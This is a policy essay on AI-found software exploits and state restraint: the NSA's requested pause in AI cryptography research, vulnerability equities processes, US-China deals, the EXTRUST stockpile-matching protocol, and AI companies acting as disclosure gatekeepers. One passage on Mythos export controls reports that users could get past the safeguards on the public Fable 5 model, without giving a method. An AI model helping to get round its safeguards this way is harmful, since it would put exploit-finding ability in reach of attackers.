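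But "all lawful purposes" restrains the government only as far as the law does, and the law barely limits what it does with exploits. The equities charter and Obama's promises to foreigners are only policy. A supplier's limits might have filled some of that gap, but the appeals court's reasoning makes this less likely, because it implies that any company able to enforce a limit can influence its product.

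The case is weaker evidence about hacking than it might appear. Anthropic and the government fought over Americans' privacy and over weapons that fire by themselves, and neither of Anthropic's limits covered breaking into foreign computers. The Decoder notes that the NSA's access to Mythos was exempt from the ban. The two sides seem not to have disagreed about hacking China and Iran.

### The pause in cryptography research

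On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the NSA also told owners and suppliers of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to newer encryption, and published a list of older methods to find and remove.

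Officials and companies had been discussing the problem since the summer. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three companies told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they might with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause.

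The press did not learn of the NSA's request to pause cryptography research until December, by which time the pauses had begun. Anthropic has done no such work since October, and Google's nearly stopped in November, according to sources cited in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News. OpenAI has also paused. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the New York Times reported that the NSA wanted any further research limited to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The NSA has since proposed that researchers doing sensitive work hold government security clearances, that companies limit their customers' ability to look for weaknesses, and that the agency get a first look at any significant finding. Reuters could not establish whether these measures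 would be binding.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some widely used encryption while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The companies have restricted access to the findings, will not publish their methods, and are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They plan to finish switching their own systems by the first half of 2027. The statement does not announce a pause, and it repeats a point by Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding the same things.

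#### Protecting the public

No single maker can patch a weakness in mathematics. Everyone who uses the affected method has to replace it, which normally takes large organisations years. Publishing the details before then would give every intelligence service and criminal gang a way to attack most of the internet. A stolen draft would do the same, and VandeHei reports that American officials feared theft by China. On this reading, the pause is an ordinary disclosure delay on an unusually large scale.

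The government's behaviour partly fits this. It warned the public sooner than the companies had expected, whereas an agency that cared only about reading other people's messages would have wanted them to keep their old encryption for as long as possible. The companies welcomed the NSA's guidance, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

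#### Protecting an advantage

The NSA is also the country's code-breaking agency. If it saw every important discovery first, it could use a weakness against foreign traffic before the rest of the world could respond, and the proposals described so far set no deadline for it to tell anyone. Even after everyone had switched away from the weak encryption, the agency could still read the messages it had already recorded. The pause applies to the companies, and no one has said that it applies to the agency's own mathematicians.

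Secrecy makes defenders' work harder. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, says that neither NIST nor the companies have named the affected methods, so defenders have to guess from the NSA's list and from rumours. A respected software maintainer inferred that the discovery concerns a widely used type of encryption based on elliptic curves. Schneier heard from a source he trusts that researchers had "broken" one such curve, in the cryptographers' technical sense. The NSA supplied that curve in the 1990s, which is bound to raise suspicion after Dual EC, but nobody has shown that the agency knew of a weakness. Soghoian thinks the most important question is who found it first, which only people with access to classified files can answer.

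The pause may not keep the secret. Soghoian told Reuters that nobody can keep "a monopoly over math". Another of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and noted an estimate that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If that estimate is right, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the time in which American researchers alone could find such weaknesses and help people prepare. If the gap is half a year, it has used about a third. Most of the internet will not have switched by the end of either period.

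#### Telling the two apart

Both motives are probably at work, as they were when the NSA strengthened IBM's method and shortened its key. The terms of the arrangement would be better evidence than anyone's stated intent. A first look would be a disclosure policy if publication followed on a fixed date, but would amount to hoarding if no date were set. It would also matter whether the NSA may use a weakness before it is published. The 2017 charter gives the board a role, since it makes the NSA responsible for submitting weaknesses in encryption that the agency has approved. Nobody has said whether the board has considered these weaknesses.

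The request also shows that the same government can both oversee AI and control its most valuable output. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. Such a review could keep a dangerous model from criminals, but it also gives the country's hackers and code-breakers an early view of every capability the companies build.

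### The lead and the two conclusions

Changes in American rules are weak evidence on whether a lead made officials more careful. If it did, the rules should have loosened as rivals caught up. The rules on attacks did loosen. Obama required presidential approval for the most consequential operations in 2012, near the height of the hacking lead, and Trump dropped the requirement in 2018. But the rules on disclosing software flaws tightened, from nothing before 2010 to a public charter in 2017. A change of president explains the first shift, and a run of leaks explains the second.

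The unqualified claim that a democracy in the lead will show restraint is hard to defend on this record. In code-breaking and hacking, the United States used its advantage whenever officials thought nobody would notice, including against allies, and with Dual EC it appears to have weakened a standard that American companies adopted. It avoided spectacular destruction, apart from its use of the atomic bomb in 1945. The reports about Mythos fit that pattern so far, but they cover only eight months and rest mostly on unnamed sources.

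Three American leads and a fourth in progress cannot show that democracies hold back more than autocracies, because no autocracy is among the leaders. The closest comparison is Russia's advantage over Ukraine, which could do little to retaliate in 2017. Russia used that advantage to release NotPetya, while the United States used a similar advantage over Iran to build the far more selective Stuxnet. This is only one pair of cases, but it fits what advocates of a democratic lead would expect. The American record on spying and hoarding supports them much less.

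The cryptography pause is the best evidence for another of their premises, that a lead leaves room for caution. Officials could hardly have asked three companies to stop if they had believed that a Chinese laboratory would publish the same result the following week. Critics of the pause share this premise but think the lead is already too short to allow one.

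## What has made states hold back, and would it work for AI-found exploits?

The American record suggests that a lead on its own doesn't make a state careful. States that have held back seem to have done so more because of fear of retaliation, fear of losing a tool by using it, law and oversight, exposure by reporters and security companies, and agreements with other states. All of these restraints developed while good exploits were scarce and people built them by hand.

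### Fear of retaliation

In the summer of 2016, Michael Daniel's staff at the White House were drafting ways to retaliate against Russia for interfering in the American election, including by hacking. Susan Rice, the national security adviser, told him to stop, as he confirmed to a Senate committee two years later. Officials worried, among other things, that Russia would respond by attacking the voting itself. That fear helped hold the United States back even though it was probably the stronger hacker. But it prevented only open disruption, as The Washington Post later reported that Obama had approved a plan to place hidden tools in Russian infrastructure.

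Most hacking carries little risk of retaliation. In Carnegie Council's *Cybersecurity, Norms, & Regulations, with Jason Healey* (2020), Healey says states mostly do little when attacked, and most have accepted cyber espionage as normal. He adds that the United States has benefited from this tolerance more than perhaps any other country. Weaker states have also taken the risk, as Iran did when it flooded American banks with traffic.

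If AI makes exploits easy to find, fear of retaliation could grow, because a victim would no longer need years of preparation to strike back. But the victim has to know whom to strike, which is harder when hackers from several countries use the same AI tools. A country with a large lead in AI could also search and patch its own systems first, so it would have less to fear than its rivals and less reason to hold back.

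### Fear of losing the tool

Using an exploit risks revealing it. No study seems to have measured how often that risk stops an operation, but agencies will give up a lot to keep a method secret. In 2017 American prosecutors dropped a child pornography case in Washington State rather than show the defence the code the FBI had used to identify visitors to a hidden website. Concern for secrecy probably also explains why the hackers behind the Exchange break-ins were careful until a patch was near.

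Losing an exploit matters less when a model can find another overnight. Valsorda (2026), who used to lead security for the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that secrecy also matters much less now, because attackers can find the same flaw with their own model. He thinks the scarce skill is working out which of a model's many reports are real.

States with AI-found exploits might still show some caution. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who now advises Anthropic, argues in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* that a government with a model that finds exploits would keep quiet about it so that nobody went looking for the flaws. He expects it to use the model for spying and pre-positioning, where an intruder gains by going unnoticed, rather than for spectacular blackouts. If he is right, the desire for secrecy will limit damage.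 But it won't keep intruders out of hospital networks, since a quiet intruder is no more likely to be caught there than in a ministry.

### Law and oversight

Germany is a strong example of courts restraining the state. In 2020 its constitutional court ruled that the right to private communication binds the country's foreign intelligence service even when it spies on foreigners abroad. Parliament rewrote the law and created an independent council that must approve much of the service's surveillance in advance, including some hacking. In 2021 the same court dismissed a complaint about police use of software flaws unknown to the vendor, but said the state has a duty to protect people's computers. Police who want to exploit a flaw must therefore weigh the danger of leaving it open, which comes close to making an equities process a constitutional requirement.

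Few countries protect foreigners this way. American limits on hacking foreigners are mostly policy, which a new president can change. Officials made the cancellations described earlier without any court telling them to. Courts don't always protect a country's own citizens either, as the spyware cases in Spain showed.

AI should weaken legal limits on targets less than it weakens reviews of individual flaws. A warrant to hack one suspect's phone covers only that phone, whether the exploit took a year to build or an hour. AI may also make oversight easier, because every instruction users give a hosted model can be recorded for inspectors to read. But inspectors would need a legal right to see those records and enough staff to interpret them.

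### Exposure

The US government tightened its rules on keeping software flaws secret mainly after leaks and press reports. Exposure has done less to stop hacking operations. The Russian unit behind the Ukrainian blackouts and the Chinese hackers hiding in American utilities both carried on after American officials publicly identified them. After journalists exposed how governments used NSO Group's Pegasus spyware, the United States restricted trade with the company in November 2021, but governments could still buy similar spyware elsewhere.

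Exposure seems to work best on governments that want something, such as votes or trade, from the people it embarrasses or angers. AI doesn't change that, but it makes getting caught less disruptive, since a group whose programs become known can have an AI agent rewrite them. AI companies can expose only the hackers who misuse their own services.

### The 2015 deal between the United States and China

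On 25 September 2015, Obama and Xi Jinping, China's president, agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", as quoted in SC Media's *China cyber incursions drop, but more focused, report*. The promise covered stealing secrets to help companies, but not ordinary spying. They also agreed on guidelines for requesting each other's help with cybercrime, and planned joint exercises and a hotline, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015*.

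Intrusions did fall, from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. These figures cover 72 suspected Chinese groups that the American security company FireEye tracked for *Redline Drawn* (2016), as reported in FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

But the fall began long before the deal. The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West*, which draws on FireEye's data, reports more than 60 operations in 2013, just over 30 by early 2015, about two dozen around the time of the deal and a handful afterwards. On those figures, roughly two-thirds of the fall came before the deal.

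People disagree about what caused the drop in Chinese economic spying on the US. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, credited several things, including embarrassment. His company Mandiant had blamed a particular Chinese army unit for economic spying in a public 2013 report, and American prosecutors charged five of the unit's officers in 2014. Mandia had an interest in this explanation, since it made his own report look effective. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* adds that the sharpest drop came in the summer before the deal, when Washington was threatening sanctions. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that some Obama officials saw the fall as proof that American pressure had worked. FireEye also pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese armed forces, which brought their hackers under central control and might have reduced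 the theft they did on the side regardless of American pressure.

Chinese hackers may also have become harder to detect or moved to targets in other countries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* notes that Kaspersky recorded a nearly threefold rise in Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries in the first seven months of 2016. FireEye still saw about 13 active groups, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?*. In March 2018 a US trade investigation found that China was still breaking into American companies for their trade secrets, The Strategist reported.

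Most likely, exposure, criminal charges and the threat of sanctions reduced one kind of hacking for a while, and the deal recorded a change already under way. That is still a good result by the standards of this field. It came from economic pressure on a country that wanted trade, and American hacking skill seems to have had little to do with it.

An agreement of this kind limits the purpose of hacking, so stealing blueprints breaks it however many exploits the thief has. That is an advantage in the AI era, because a limit on stockpiles would mean little to a state that can refill its stock in a week. But outsiders could judge whether China was complying only because they could detect intrusions, attribute them and guess at their purpose. AI agents that attack hundreds of organisations with a widely shared tool make each of those steps harder.

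### Voluntary norms

In July 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for state behaviour online. One is that states should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share information about remedies. It doesn't oblige a state to report the flaws its own spies find. The American charter is compatible with it, and China can say the same of the RMSV, which encourages researchers to tell makers about flaws.

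Under another norm, states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure in breach of their legal obligations. On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the norms. Russian hackers cut off power in Ukraine the same day.

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to address commercial hacking tools. In April 2025, more than 20 governments endorsed its code of practice for states that buy or regulate such tools. The code asks them to use the tools lawfully and precisely, supervise their use and be open about their policies. The endorsers included Greece, Italy and Poland, which have had spyware scandals of their own. But nobody can enforce the code, and Israel, where several of the best-known sellers began, was not among the endorsers.

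AI makes the code look incomplete, because a government that once needed a spyware company could use a general model to find flaws and build exploits itself. The code could still matter for governments that lack the staff to do this. Spyware companies will presumably use the same models to supply them.

### Replacing the equities process

In September, Healey and Daniel called for the United States to move beyond its Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Any replacement has to handle more vulnerabilities than a committee of officials from ten departments could review.

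The board could set rules for classes of flaws and check how agencies apply them. A rule might require an agency to disclose any flaw in software that hospitals use unless the board agrees otherwise, or any flaw that a publicly available model also finds. Suppose an agency keeps 900 flaws in a year and 45 of them break the rules. If the board examined 100 of the 900 at random, about as many as it reviewed in a year under Obama, it would have a better than 99% chance of catching at least one violation. The check would fail if the agency could leave flaws off the list, so an inspector would also need the logs of the model that found them.

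A second problem is that the president can rewrite the charter. Willcockson's *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* proposes a statute that would make coordinated disclosure the default. Days after WannaCry in 2017, members of Congress from both parties introduced the PATCH Act, which would have put the review board into law, but it never passed. Third Way's *To Patch or Not to Patch* instead recommended seven steps that President Biden could take to make the process more transparent while keeping the government's flexibility.

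Defenders of flexibility have a point, because a law written in 2017 would have been designed for a few hundred flaws a year. The stronger objection to a statute is that it would be hard to enforce. A hospital can't sue over a flaw it has never heard of, and courts usually defer to the government on secrets. A legal default would need an independent inspector with access to the files, like those in Britain and Australia. Even so, a statute would stop a president from quietly reversing the default, which neither the charter nor Third Way's steps could do.

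The government now also receives reports of flaws that other people find. Its clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, collects reports of AI-found flaws, checks them and removes duplicates, according to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a legal briefing. Gold Eagle is meant to get flaws fixed, but China's platform also has a defensive purpose on paper, and it passes reports to organisations that work for its spies. The 2017 charter exempts outside researchers' flaws from review if the government means to disclose them quickly, so any new process should state whether the NSA's hackers may use a Gold Eagle report before the patch comes out. Luta Security, a company that advises on vulnerability disclosure, points out that Gold Eagle can coordinate only the people who take part in it.

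### A catch-up period for defenders

China Books Review's *Before parity*, an essay written shortly before President Trump met Xi in May 2026, proposes a pause after each jump in capability. When a new model crosses an agreed threshold above the state of the art, the leading country would observe a "defensive catch-up period" so defenders could patch. China would promise the same restraint if one of its models overtook America's. The United States would also commit not to target civilian infrastructure. In exchange for Chinese restraint, it could let important Chinese companies have Mythos search their code, with Anthropic's engineers running the tests.

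The essay itself raises the main objection, which is that if the history of nuclear weapons is a guide, China won't negotiate seriously until it has comparable capabilities, because an earlier agreement would lock in its inferiority. Since the essay was published, Chinese models have come within about half a year of American ones, which should make talks easier. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that in May the two governments said they would reopen their dialogue on AI safety, paused since 2024.

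The length of the period is a bigger problem. Organisations take about eight months on average to patch, so a period long enough for ordinary users would outlast the lead. Hurrying is expensive and may cause outages. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. They also describe a week in November when outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA, which suggested that rushed patches were breaking things. A shorter period would help software companies more than the hospitals that use their software.

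A rival also couldn't tell whether the leader was keeping its word. The leader could appear to be observing a defensive pause while an intelligence agency secretly used the model to explore attacks, as the NSA reportedly did with Mythos. The pause would have to bind intelligence agencies as well as companies to mean anything, and no government has offered that.

### Comparing stockpiles without revealing them

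Two rival states may be hoarding the same flaw. Each would be safer if somebody fixed it, but neither will show the other its list of flaws. In *EXTRUST*, Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues (2023) propose a way to find the flaws they share while keeping the rest secret. They assume that a state knows a hoarded flaw also threatens its own computers, and that it will be more willing to give the flaw up once it learns that somebody else has it.

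Each state first describes every flaw in a standard form that gives the type of mistake, the product affected and the name of the faulty function. A hash function turns this description into a short code, and identical descriptions always produce identical codes. In the simplest system, states would put their codes on a shared list and look for matches. Reinhold and colleagues built a prototype of this and showed why it is unsafe. There are few enough plausible descriptions that a rival could generate them, hash each one and compare the results with the list without anyone noticing.

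Their better version uses multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without seeing one another's data, much as colleagues could work out their average salary without revealing their own. It runs in these steps:

1. Each state enters its hashed flaws, and adds random dummy entries so that nobody can tell how many real ones it has.
2. For every entry it also supplies two random keys.
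3. The joint calculation returns the second key if another state has entered the same flaw, and the first key if none has.
4. Everyone sees the returned keys, but only the state that chose a pair of keys knows which flaw they belong to and what the answer means.

A state therefore learns that somebody else holds its flaw, but not who. It can then tell the maker, though nothing forces it to.

In a simulation with five linked servers, a calculation as large as five states with 500 flaws each would need took about 31 minutes. Reinhold and colleagues estimate 49 minutes for 1,000 flaws each. If the time kept growing at that rate, 10,000 flaws each would take about six hours, so the method could still handle AI-sized stockpiles. Adding states would slow it more than adding flaws, because the work grows with the square of the number of states.

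The political limits are harder to overcome. All the states have to cooperate for every comparison, and no governments are known to have tried it. Two experts must also describe the same flaw in exactly the same way, and nobody had tested whether they would. Vaguer descriptions would produce more matches, but some would be false, and a state that gave up a valuable flaw because of a false match would probably leave the arrangement. States could also keep their best flaws off the list.

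AI also worsens the risk of false entries. A state could enter flaws it doesn't have, using descriptions that a model rates as plausible, and any match would reveal that a rival holds the real flaw. The protocol prevents a state from testing guesses privately, but not from entering them as its own flaws. A limit on entries would help, but it would also exclude real flaws.

AI also makes the basic idea more useful, since similar models often find the same flaws. Agencies could find some of that overlap by running their rivals' public models, so EXTRUST would be most useful for flaws found by unreleased models or skilled people. It would do little about a state that keeps no stockpile and searches for a flaw whenever it needs one. Reinhold and colleagues suggest that bug-bounty programmes and researchers could also enter the flaws they find, and an AI company could presumably do the same.

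### AI companies as gatekeepers

Buchanan describes Project Glasswing as one of the first attempts by a private company to run its own "almost multinational" equities process. Anthropic chose disclosure, but it also decided who could search for flaws first. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, said in the same discussion that government equities processes work well only when makers fix the flaws reported to them, and that makers have sometimes been slow to do so.

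That has been a problem for Anthropic as well. Six weeks into the project, it said that researchers and partners had found more than 23,000 flaws in over 1,000 open-source projects (Cimpanu, 2026, *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*). Luta Security later noted that makers had patched only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid flaws on Anthropic's public dashboard, which had stopped updating its count of fixes in May. By September the dashboard showed 421 known patches for 2,300 disclosed flaws, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy. Some of the reports are also wrong. *Policy Pulse* reports that the maintainer of curl, a tool that many programs use to transfer data, found that only one of five flaws Mythos had reported in it was a recognised vulnerability.

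A gatekeeper also has to choose whom to protect. Chatham House notes that most of the named launch partners were American technology companies and banks, and that much of the world had no access to Mythos. A British agency did get access, and Anthropic offered it to the EU after talks. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that OpenAI published a five-stage plan in October that lets software maintainers decide who learns about a flaw first. The plan is modelled on work with the volunteers behind PHP, a language that runs many websites. It shifts some power away from the AI company, though a small volunteer team may not know which hospitals depend on its code.

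#### Government pressure

Anthropic restricted the model's release but gave access to agencies of the American government, which hoards software flaws. An executive order in June also asked developers to let the government test new models for up to 30 days before release. *Policy Pulse* points out that this gives the government early notice but not defenders.

Officials can also restrict access themselves. The export-control order on Mythos 5 followed a warning from Amazon on 12 June that users could get past the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version. According to the Stimson Center, the order covered all foreign nationals and was so hard to comply with that Anthropic withdrew both models. The center warns that a government can use such powers for safety or to punish a company that displeases it. The Pentagon had already tried to cut Anthropic off over its limits on military use, so other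 companies have reason to be careful about refusing the government.

#### Commercial interest

Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public in 2026. A reputation for caution may help with that, but so do sales. The company released Fable 5 two months after deciding that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for the public, and added safeguards that sent risky requests to a weaker model. Whether or not the timing was right, the people who decided had money at stake. Chatham House also reports that some technology companies lobbied against an earlier draft of the June order, which would have given the government longer to test. An intelligence agency has its own bias towards keeping flaws secret, but it doesn't lose customers to a rival when it waits.

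#### Rival models

A company can guard only its own model, and rivals' models are just months behind. Resilient Cyber reported that Google's analysts confirmed in the spring the first documented case of attackers using AI to find and exploit a zero-day. *Policy Pulse* reported that three laboratories declared or restricted strong hacking abilities within 72 hours in early September.

So a gatekeeper controls who searches first for some months after each new model. If used well, those months could shrink the stockpiles even of governments that have made no agreement, which neither fear nor law has done. Once Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw, no agency that was hoarding it can use it against updated devices. Mosk's figures on zero-days in use showed no sign of this effect by September.
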